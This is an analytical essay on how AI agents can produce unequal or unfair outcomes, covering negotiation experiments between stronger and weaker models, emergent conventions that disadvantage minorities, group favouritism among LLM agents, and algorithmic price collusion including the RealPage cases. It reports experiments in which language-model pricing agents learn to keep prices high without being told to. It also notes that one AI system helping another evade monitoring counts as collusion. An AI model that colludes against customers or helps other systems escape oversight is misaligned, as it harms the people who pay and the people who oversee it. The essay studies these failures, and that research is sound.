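Clara and David had agents of equal skill, but Hammond and colleagues worry, in their ethics chapter, about a world in which stronger or more numerous agents persuade, outbargain or exploit weaker ones. In early 2025, they judged that AI capabilities were not much more unequally distributed than other internet services. They expected this to change if users could get better performance by paying for more computation each time they used a model.

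*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) develops this into a framework that separates three dimensions along which agents can be unequal. Two of its four authors, Lewis Hammond and Iason Gabriel, also worked on the taxonomy.

Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. The obstacle may be structural, such as a service that isn't sold in their country, or practical, such as the price, a lack of support for their language or not knowing how to use the agent. Sharp and colleagues add that a working agent needs tools and software around the language model, so access to the model alone isn't enough. Some people choose not to use agents, so a difference in use isn't always caused by a barrier.

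An agent's quality includes its knowledge and reasoning, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. These don't always improve together. A cheap agent may reason well but lack access to databases that a more expensive one can search. No disposition is best for every task, because aggressiveness may help in a negotiation but cause trouble in customer service.

Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. A buyer with fifty agents can approach fifty sellers at once. Several weaker agents may sometimes outperform one stronger agent, particularly if they use different models or tools, but adding near-copies of the same agent helps much less.

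These differences affect different parts of the bargaining problem. Someone without an agent, like Rosa, may not be a party at all. A difference in agent quality may move the agreement along the frontier, giving one person more and the other less. Extra agents can do the same, or they can create waste, as when an assistant books every restaurant in town and tables stand empty. Of these outcomes, only the waste is a conflict by definition.

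Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology because users can delegate whole tasks to them on a large scale, and because the agents then compete directly with each other. This is plausible, though neither feature is unique to AI. A company with fifty lawyers already delegates on a large scale, and its lawyers compete directly with the other side's. Sharp and colleagues recognise the comparison, but leave open whether inequality between agents should meet the standards people apply to inequality in human legal or financial advice, or stricter ones.

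### What happened when unequal agents traded

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each employee got a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system for a week, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

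Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods. No one carried out the deals that Haiku made.

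Participants were randomly assigned a model, so the mixed markets give fairly good evidence of the model's effect. Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

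The missing deals may be evidence of conflict, since some of them would probably have benefited both sides, but the price differences are not, because every extra dollar for the seller of the bike came from its buyer. An analyst looking for conflict in these markets could find that Haiku's users traded too little, but would have no reason to record that they also traded on worse terms.

The participants might not have reported it either. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. These were volunteers from an AI company trading minor possessions, and people might still notice a bad deal on a house. But if the finding holds more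 widely, complaints will be a poor way to discover this kind of harm.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models, though with no real owners or buyers. Nine models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property, each playing both buyer and seller against every model. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. To compare strong and weak agents, they used 39 cases that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline.

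Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with a weaker model raised the average price by 1–2% when the model was the buyer and lowered it by 7–14% when it was the seller. These are changes in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe the second result as sellers earning up to 14% less, and profit could fall by much more. A seller who paid $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 70% of the profit. The average price was also about $1.4 million, so property dominates the results, and the percentages may not apply to smaller purchases such as phones.

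The choice of seller's agent affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer's agent. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. Against a GPT-3.5 buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by as much as 14.9 points. In this experiment, a shop with a weak agent stood to lose more per sale than a customer with one. Zhu and colleagues are more concerned about customers, who may use small models on their phones against merchants with large models in data centres and lose a little on every purchase.

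### Better models or better instructions

Differences between people can matter even when everyone has the same model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents negotiating the sale of a used Toyota. If there was no deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between would split a $4,000 surplus. Participants wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus if their agents captured more of the surplus.

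Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste or need shouldn't have affected the results. Yet the outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and gender and personality helped predict results even though the agents had no information about either. The study calls the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goals "machine fluency", and suggests that this could become a new source of inequality.

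The car example also shows the limits of conflict as a category. If the agents fail to agree, $4,000 is lost and the outcome is a conflict. If they agree on $20,000, each side gains $2,000. If they agree on $21,900, the buyer gains $100 and the seller gains $3,900, which is just as efficient. Imas and colleagues found that results clustered at an even split and at a surplus of zero. A surplus of zero can mean that there was no deal, but a buyer who pays the full $22,000 also gets zero, and that sale is not a conflict.

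The findings on models and instructions seem to contradict each other. Anthropic found that the model mattered and that telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no significant difference, whereas Imas and colleagues found that instructions mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. Anthropic acknowledges the tension. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic's participants didn't write their own instructions. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes, and Anthropic based the instructions on their answers, which would have reduced any advantage from skill at writing them. Anthropic also looked mainly at aggressiveness, which is only one way instructions can differ.

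A much larger competition supports the view that instructions matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that it included 182,812 negotiations between agents instructed by 286 people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an analysis of the competition, found that warmth was associated with reaching agreement and gaining more value. Dominance was associated with longer conversations, which were in turn associated with deadlock. A dominant agent may therefore sometimes cause a conflict in the taxonomy's sense as well as an unequal bargain.

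Neither line of research establishes how large the differences would be in everyday use. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that experiments with fully autonomous negotiators leave out how much control users keep. Haiku's users might have rejected $38 for the bike if the agent had asked them first, though they would have needed some idea of what a better agent could get.

The remedy depends on whether the disadvantage comes from the model or the instructions. The subsidised access to AI that Hammond and colleagues suggest would help someone who uses Haiku because Opus is too expensive. It would do less for someone who has Opus but can't explain to it what they want, unless the agent were also good at finding out.

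### Whether the weaker side still gained

Being free to refuse a bad deal does not guarantee that everyone who trades gains. In the used car example, both sides do gain, but only because the example is designed that way and the price stays between $18,000 and $22,000. A buyer who pays $21,900 is $100 better off than at the dealer's but has done badly compared with other buyers.

Project Deal probably worked in a similar way for most trades. We can't be certain because, although the interviews asked people how much they wanted for their belongings, Anthropic reports differences in price and not the gain from each trade. If the owner of the bike would have accepted $30, the owner gained $8 from Haiku's sale at $38 and $35 from Opus's sale at $65. Not every purchase was so clearly worthwhile. In the real market, where every agent was Opus, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical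 to the one he already owned.

Zhu and colleagues told agents to refuse any deal above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost, but some agents accepted such deals and left their principals worse off. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, exceeded the budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers included budgets too low for any acceptable deal to see whether agents would walk away, so these rates don't predict how often this would happen in a shop. They do show that being free to refuse a deal is weak protection when an agent makes the decision.

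A sale at a loss may not be a conflict. Suppose a seller's agent accepts $90 for a phone that cost the seller $100 and is worth $120 to the buyer. The seller loses $10 and would have done better to refuse. But cancelling the sale would deprive the buyer of a $30 gain, and a higher price would also leave the buyer worse off, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier. An efficient outcome can therefore leave someone worse off than if they had never negotiated. The bargaining solutions rule this out because they never give anyone less than the disagreement point, which is a substantial advantage of using them.

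Zhu and colleagues call the negotiations zero-sum. This is right once the agents are certain to make a deal, because the price then only moves money between them, but it isn't right for the decision to trade. In the phone example, any sale creates $20 of value. Calling the whole negotiation zero-sum would put it among the settings the taxonomy excludes, even though conflict is meant to cover the possible loss of that $20.

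"No deal" is also only one possible comparison. The seller of the bike might have got more by bargaining in person than Haiku got. That alternative may disappear. Sharp and colleagues warn that if public services come to assume that everyone has an agent, people without one could be at a disadvantage they don't have today. Somebody may then be better off with a poor agent than with none, and still be worse off than before agents became common.

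### Inequalities that agents might reduce

Unequal agents could still make society more equal, because society is already unequal without them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare prices, contest an unfair charge or cancel a subscription that its user had given up trying to cancel. Many agents together could identify a common grievance and coordinate a complaint.

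Sharp and colleagues make a similar case for public services. Filling in forms and claiming benefits takes time, and the burden falls disproportionately on people with low incomes. Widely available agents could take over much of that work. Sharp and colleagues also cite studies in which generative AI raised the productivity of less experienced workers, but note that people in those studies used AI as a tool. It is far from clear that agents that run a whole process themselves would have the same effect.

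A tenant can gain from having an AI agent and still lose out because the landlord has a better one. For example, a landlord with a lawyer keeps a tenant's entire $1,000 deposit because the tenant can't afford to contest it. Later, the tenant gets a free agent and recovers $400, but the landlord keeps the other $600 with the help of a premium agent. If the landlord owed the full deposit, the better agent has cost the tenant $600, though the tenant is still $400 better off than before. Both divisions of the $1,000 are efficient, so the definition of conflict covers neither the remaining unfairness nor the improvement.

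The available experiments don't measure whether agents narrow such older inequalities. Project Deal compared people who had different agents, but didn't compare them with people who had none. The results from Zhu and colleagues are mixed. Buyers' agents with large budgets tended to settle early and got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than agents with the tightest budgets, which would cost richer users more. But the agents that overspent did so when budgets were low, and users with low budgets can least afford it.

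Much may depend on who controls access. Pattison and colleagues describe online platforms that block agents through technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits, often without distinguishing malicious programs from agents sent by customers to do things the customers are entitled to do. They propose that people should normally be able to delegate whatever access they already have. This would help the tenant if the landlord's online system refused to deal with agents, but it wouldn't reduce the landlord's advantage from having a better agent.

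Sharp and colleagues discuss a more ambitious proposal, "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. It treats agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want from life. The proposal sets a minimum but allows some people to have better agents or more of them. The minimum is harder to set when agents compete, because an agent that is good enough against a human clerk may not be against the agent that replaces the clerk. A failure mode for unfair outcomes, which a later section considers, would also need to specify how good an agent must be.

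## Selection pressures and conventions that disadvantage a group

Clara's and David's agents had to work out a division from scratch. Agents that deal with each other thousands of times may instead settle into a habit of giving one kind of customer more than another without negotiating. The 2025 taxonomy has ten categories, and selection pressures comes closest to explaining how such a habit could form.

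Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to their environment. For today's most powerful models, the main pressure is training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score on some objective. Selection continues after release through the choices of developers, users and regulators. Selection pressures differ from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nobody can adapt.

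Hammond and colleagues are particularly concerned about dispositions, traits such as deceptiveness that affect how an agent pursues whatever goal it has. Human evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and competitive training could favour the same traits in AI systems. A model that learns from human writing or ratings can also pick up human biases, including those about sex and ethnicity.

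*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) gives an example from older models. Agents decided how much money to entrust to another player, and most models sent more if the player was a woman. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more to women than to players of unstated gender, and $0.21 less to men.

In all these cases, the agents themselves are flawed. But a group of agents can also come to treat some people unfairly without prejudice, spite or biased data.

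### A convention that works and is unfair

A convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that a group shares. People could drive on the left or the right, for example, as long as everyone chose the same side. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, applies evolutionary game theory to conventions that leave some groups with less. The theory studies how successful behaviours spread through a population.

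Much of this work uses the demand game, which John Nash introduced in 1950. As O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, two people each claim part of a resource, and both get what they asked for if the claims are compatible. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) uses a version with ten units, in which each person can claim 4, 5 or 6. If the claims total more than 10, both get nothing.

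Suppose the players belong to two groups, Blues and Greens, and can see each other's group. Each cell below gives Blue's payoff, then Green's.

| | Green claims 4 | Green claims 5 | Green claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue claims 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Blue claims 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Blue claims 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that Blues always claim 6 from Greens, and Greens always claim 4 from Blues. A Green who claims 5 gets nothing, because the two claims total 11 and only 10 units are available. A Blue who claims 5 gets 5 and leaves one unit unclaimed. Nobody gains by changing alone, so the convention is stable. It also wastes nothing, so it is on the Pareto frontier and isn't a conflict. Yet the groups differ only in name, so nothing about them justifies the unequal split.

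Group labels can even reduce waste. Bruner explains that in a population without visible groups, everyone may come to claim 5, but people can also get stuck in a mixture where some claim 4 and others claim 6. With these payoffs, the mixture settles at two-thirds claiming 4 and one-third claiming 6. A claim of 6 then succeeds two times in three, so it earns 4 on average, the same as the safe claim of 4. Everyone averages 4 when they could have had 5, because some pairs claim too little and others too much.

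If the groups then become visible and Blues claim 6 while Greens claim 4, the waste disappears. Greens still get 4, so Blues get the entire gain.

A convention can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. In one of Bruner's examples, 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens happen to claim 6, and everyone else claims 4. A claim of 4 always succeeds, but a claim of 6 succeeds only against a claim of 4. A Blue who claims 6 therefore succeeds against 70% of Greens and averages 4.2, slightly better than claiming 4. A Green who claims 6 succeeds against only 40% of Blues and averages 2.4. If people copy whichever claim gets more on average, more Blues and fewer Greens will claim 6, and each change strengthens the incentive for the other.

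### Why the smaller group may settle for less

If the groups are the same size, each has the same chance of coming out ahead. Bruner simulated what happens when one is smaller, using a standard model of learning called the replicator dynamic. In each round, the share of a group that uses a strategy changes in proportion to how well the strategy pays:

new share = old share × (strategy's average payoff ÷ group's average payoff)

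A strategy that earns 10% more than the group's average becomes 10% more common. People meet at random, within and across groups, and can make different claims depending on whom they meet. Suppose Greens are a tenth of the population. Greens can then end up with the smaller share in four steps.

1. About nine in ten of a Green's encounters are with Blues, but only about one in ten of a Blue's are with Greens. How Greens deal with Blues largely determines what Greens earn, whereas how Blues deal with Greens hardly affects what Blues earn.
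2. Greens therefore adapt quickly to Blues, because a bad strategy costs them a lot. Blues adapt slowly to Greens.
3. At the start, the Blues' claims are mixed. If a third of them make each claim, a Green who claims 4 gets 4, one who claims 5 averages 3.3, and one who claims 6 averages 2. Greens learn to claim 4. Claiming 5 would be better than claiming 4 only if fewer than a fifth of Blues claimed 6.
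4. Blues now meet Greens who nearly always claim 4, so a claim of 6 nearly always succeeds. Blues gradually learn to make it, and after that neither group has a reason to change.

When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of Bruner's simulations ended in an equal split, and the rest favoured each group equally often. When the minority was 1% of the population, it ended up with the smaller share in about 62% of simulations and the larger share in less than 7%. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that the slower-evolving of two species can gain the advantage.

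A minority can reduce the harm by keeping to itself, but this doesn't make the unfair convention less likely to develop. In Bruner's example, a minority of 20% has 80% of its encounters with the majority, while the majority has 20% of its encounters with the minority. If people mix less, these figures might fall to 64% and 16%. Members of the minority would then have to accept the smaller share less often, but the convention would be just as likely to develop because the ratio between the two figures would still be four to one.

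In *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), O'Connor used agent-based models and found that the effect also occurs when people interact through social networks, and that risk aversion and a preference for one's own group make it stronger. Risk aversion plausibly matters because a claim of 4 is the only one that never fails.

*On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) provides some evidence from human participants as well. In 14 trials with 112 participants in total, members of the minority groups ended up with fewer resources. This makes the mechanism more credible, although a laboratory game cannot show how much real inequality the mechanism accounts for.

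### Objections to the models

The explanation assumes that people can recognise each other's group but can't change their own. It also assumes that they repeat or copy successful behaviour, and do so faster when more is at stake. Bruner tested some of these assumptions and found that the effect doesn't always hold.

The disadvantage vanishes under a different learning rule, called best response, because both groups then adapt at the same speed. In each round, the same fraction of each group switches to whatever would have worked best in the previous round. The disadvantage also weakens when people misidentify each other's group. With a minority of 25%, it persists only if people identify the other person's group correctly more than 95% of the time. Below that, the equal split becomes overwhelmingly likely.

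Being in a minority is not always a disadvantage, because adapting quickly helps in some games. Suppose two people want to meet, but one group prefers the coffeehouse and the other the teahouse. In simulations where coffee drinkers made up 5% of the population, over 64% of runs ended with mixed pairs meeting at the coffeehouse. The demand game is different because the safest choice against an unpredictable majority is also the one that yields least when the players' demands are compatible.

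A more basic objection is that many disadvantaged groups aren't minorities. Women are about half of most populations, so their numbers alone can't explain why they get less across a whole society. O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* offers other explanations, including unequal disagreement points, and a review of the book notes that violence against women can create and enforce this inequality. Bruner and O'Connor, in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (2015), model academics who divide the credit for joint work. In their model, the less powerful partner does worse when the other has less to lose if the collaboration fails or could earn more alone. Clara had the same advantage when she could rent another computer, but here it shapes a convention as well as a single bargain.

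Bruner claims only that group size can cause disadvantage even without prejudice, not that it causes most real disadvantage. This narrower claim is well supported, and it means that removing bias from every individual may not be enough to prevent disadvantage.

Whether AI agents would behave like Bruner's populations depends on how they learn. If users replace agents whose earnings fall, the agents that serve a minority might adapt sooner, as in the replicator model. If a developer updates the same fraction of every group's agents on a fixed schedule, the best response model may fit better and the effect may not appear.

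### Conventions among language models

Language models can develop conventions without being told to. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They usually used populations of 24 agents, all running on the same model. Two agents at a time each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own last five interactions, and their prompts didn't mention a wider population.

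The populations still came to agree on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even with models that started with no measurable preference. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time when they had no memory, which is consistent with chance. By their third interaction, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

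The agents reacted differently to failure depending on whether they had tried M or Q first. After trying M and then Q and failing to match both times, agents went back to M 84.8% of the time. When they had tried Q and then M, again without a match, they went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. A test of each agent's first choice would have missed this difference, which is why Ashery and colleagues argue that developers need to test groups as well as individual agents.

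Ashery and colleagues use "collective bias" to mean that a population tends to settle on one of several equally good options. In their experiment this doesn't disadvantage any social group, because both agents get 100 points whichever letter they agree on. The same process could be unfair if the options rewarded groups differently. If M stood for "Blues claim 6" and Q for "Greens claim 6", a population that drifted towards M would favour Blues, even if no agent had started with a preference. Ashery and colleagues leave conventions about gender and race to future work.

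They also added agents that always used the rival letter. With enough of these agents, the whole population switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had already adopted. These agents won by never adapting, whereas Bruner's minority loses because it adapts first. The two results are compatible, and they show that a group's size matters less than how readily its members give way.

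### Agents that can see group labels

More recent experiments give agents group labels, which the demand game requires and the naming game lacks. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then measured favouritism in separate decisions by subtracting the points an agent gave to the other group from the points it gave to its own.

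The results depended heavily on whether the agent could keep points for itself. When GPT-4.1 mini had to give all ten points away, the group label alone produced favouritism of 6.2 points, and the ten rounds of history added only 0.4. When it could keep points, the label's effect fell to 1.8 and history's effect rose to 3.8. This casts doubt on experiments without that option. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), for instance, 64 agents divided rewards between members of different groups but could never keep any for themselves.

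Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents whose group had always shared equally showed little or no favouritism. Agents whose group had favoured the other group did the same, on every model. GPT-6 Astra divided points equally in 590 of 592 decisions in the live societies, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points when given an invented history in which each group had favoured itself. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed, not expressing loyalty to a group.

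This looks much like a convention, and it extends to people who had no part in creating it. Most models treated strangers according to the strangers' group label. The stronger models could make exceptions for individuals, and gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. The four smallest OpenAI models favored their own group.

However, favouritism doesn't necessarily leave either group with less. If four Blues and four Greens each give 8 points to their own side and 2 to the other, both groups receive 40 points a round. In another of Chen's experiments, groups started with different amounts of wealth, and poor agents favoured their own group more than rich agents did. On 11 of 15 models, the poor group gained more wealth than the rich one. But on 11 models, an agent that had just joined a group got about 1 point when an established member got about 9.

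Chen cites earlier simulations in which labels led to lasting inequality, so the evidence is mixed. The size of these effects is also uncertain. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini but not on the nine stronger models. Because one agent decides each division, the experiments don't test what happens when two agents make competing claims.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied labels that show an agent's model family, which existing systems can reveal by accident. Groups of 9 to 25 agents had to elect a leader or vote members out until only a few remained. In all 24 experiments where agents could see labels, they split into factions that followed the labels, even when the labels were false. No factions formed in the 12 experiments without labels.

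Visible labels reduced the success rate on the cooperative tasks from 96% to 81%. The taxonomy covers this loss well, as miscoordination. But the agents lost nothing by being voted out, so the experiment can't show whether factions would leave one group worse off. If the same votes decided which agents' principals kept a contract, the agents could succeed at every task and still keep excluding the same people.

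### Whether selection pressures explain the unfairness

Selection pressures can explain an unfair convention even though no failure mode covers it. Hammond and colleagues recommend research in evolutionary game theory and describe how a behaviour's success can depend on how common it is. This is how claims of 6 spread among Blues. Their account of selection also includes users' choices. Suppose a Green's shopping agent holds out for 5 and repeatedly gets nothing, so the Green switches to one that settles for 4. The switch is sensible for the Green, but it leaves one fewer agent to challenge the convention.

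However, Hammond and colleagues say that this part of the taxonomy is mainly about the behaviour of individual agents. A tester could find that the Green's agent claims less from Blues than from other Greens, but it would be hard to call this an undesirable disposition when claiming more would earn nothing. A convention doesn't clearly belong under emergent agency either, because it is not obviously a goal or a capability.

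The category also does badly on the measurement test. The same learning process can produce an equal split or an unequal one, so an observer can't infer unfairness from the presence of selection. The taxonomy's own case study is Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which populations of agents played a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time, GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the results with the average resources per agent, which also doesn't show how evenly resources were shared. The average would be the same whether every agent had 5 or half had 6 and half had 4.

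The remedies have similar gaps. To prevent miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues suggest choosing norms that agents can understand and enforce and that benefit everyone involved. The rule that Blues get 6 and Greens get 4 meets all three conditions, because it is simple, anyone who claims too much gets nothing, and both sides do better than with no deal.

One of their remedies for conflict is more promising. Some researchers argue that agents should choose between solutions in a way that respects symmetry, so that players in identical positions are treated identically. This would rule out the unequal convention, because Blues and Greens differ only in name. It would help less if Blues also had better alternatives, because the groups' positions would no longer be identical.

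Another option is to hide group labels from the agents. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend this to prevent factions, and Bruner's results suggest that it could also prevent unfair conventions, which depend on agents reliably recognising groups. Hiding group membership may be difficult when agents act for people, because an agent could infer someone's group from their name, address or way of writing. An auditor would also need the labels to check whether Greens were getting less. Del Giudice and colleagues propose that the software coordinating the agents keep the labels, while the agents see only what they need for the task. This could let an auditor compare what each group receives.

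## Collusion and the people who pay for it

Of the three failure modes, collusion comes closest to a distributive concept, because it normally requires someone to lose. The loser is usually outside the colluding group, such as a customer with no say in the arrangement. In the demand game, by contrast, Blues get their larger share from Greens who take part in the bargain.

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, which they describe as secretive cooperation "at the expense of one or more other parties" that usually breaks a law, a rule or an ethical standard. Under their definition, a simple pricing algorithm can collude without any intent, because it may learn that high prices are profitable, and existing law may not forbid the result.

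Collusion covers a kind of harm that conflict leaves out. Suppose two bakeries' pricing agents each add $1 to the price of a loaf, and customers buy as much bread as before. This counts as collusion, but it isn't a conflict because the money only moves from the customers to the bakeries.

The broader definition of collusion doesn't require anyone to be harmed. If one AI system helps another evade monitoring, they are colluding even if nobody has suffered yet. Collusion in markets nearly always harms someone, but the definition doesn't depend on who.

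### One overcharge and two households

Suppose petrol stations collude and raise the price of petrol by 10%. One household spends 8% of its budget on petrol and another spends 2%. If both buy as much as before, the overcharge costs the first household 0.8% of its budget and the second 0.2%.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Spending on petrol before the overcharge | $2,400 (8%) | $3,000 (2%) |
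| Cost of the 10% overcharge | $240 | $300 |
| Cost as a share of budget | 0.8% | 0.2% |

An investigator who adds up the overcharges will find a loss of $540. Household B pays most of it, but household A loses four times as large a share of its budget. If A buys a tenth less petrol to save money, its overcharge falls to $216. The investigator would then record a smaller loss, although the family would be making fewer trips.

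The collusion category distinguishes the petrol stations from their customers, but not household A from household B. That may not matter for the remedy, because restoring the old price would help both households, and would help A more in proportion to its budget. It matters more when a regulator can pursue only one case. If the choice were between a $10 million overcharge on business-class flights and an $8 million overcharge on bus fares, many people would want the regulator to choose the bus case, even though the overcharge is smaller.

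### Evidence from petrol stations

The taxonomy's case study of collusion in a real market is German petrol retailing. Hammond and colleagues report that pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Those figures come from a 2020 working paper, and the study appeared in a journal in 2024 as Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

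Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no record of which stations used it. Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in pricing that suggested a station had adopted the software, and most of these occurred around the time it became available. Stations might have adopted it because their margins were already changing, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters as a separate source of variation.

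Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, a station with no competitors should have benefited too.

The results also give a limited indication of which drivers paid more. Drivers in towns with two stations paid more if both stations adopted, but not if only one did. Drivers in towns with one station saw no increase, but had probably been paying a high price already. Margins at the pump don't show drivers' incomes.

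### Pricing agents based on language models

The German study couldn't observe the algorithms at work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a simulated market. Two agents, each acting for a different firm, set a price in each of 300 periods. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

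The main experiment used GPT-4, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. One set told the agent to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The other reminded it that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, and total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A seller could therefore charge its customers more by choosing a phrase that looks harmless.

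To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the agents' explanations, since what a model writes about price wars may not affect the prices it sets. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

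The simulation has customers only in the form of an equation. If the currency is scaled so that each unit costs the firm 1 to make, firm 1's sales are

*q*₁ = 100 × *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) ÷ (*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, and firm 2's sales follow the same pattern. We can read the 100 as the number of potential buyers, and the final 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. Competing firms would each charge about 1.47, and about 94 of the 100 people would buy. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93, and only about 73 would buy.

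The 73 who still buy pay the overcharge. The other 21 go without, so a calculation based on receipts would miss them. The equation doesn't include income, so it can't be used to determine whether those 21 are poor. Fish and colleagues can therefore show that collusion harms consumers as a whole, but not which consumers it harms most.

Agents can also collude by each leaving part of a market to the others. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents for competing firms decided how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between them. How much people lose would then depend on what they buy. If one firm concentrated on coffee and left baby milk to another, families with babies could lose even if they bought no coffee.

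Some companies have begun to use generative AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Their experiment has prompted work on prevention, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). But the experiment simulated a market with two firms, so it can't establish how often collusion would occur among many sellers whose customers can look elsewhere.

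### Rents set by shared software

The best-known dispute over algorithmic pricing concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate that the software covers about 4.2 million homes, roughly a tenth of all US rentals, and cite a report that managers accept 80–90% of its recommendations. Starting in late 2022, tenants sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents.

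Most of the main cases have ended in settlements. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using landlords' confidential data to help competitors set rents. North Carolina's own case remained active after the approval, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

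The tenants' class action ended in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements don't prove that anyone colluded. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and Angeion Group's settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court had not decided who was right.

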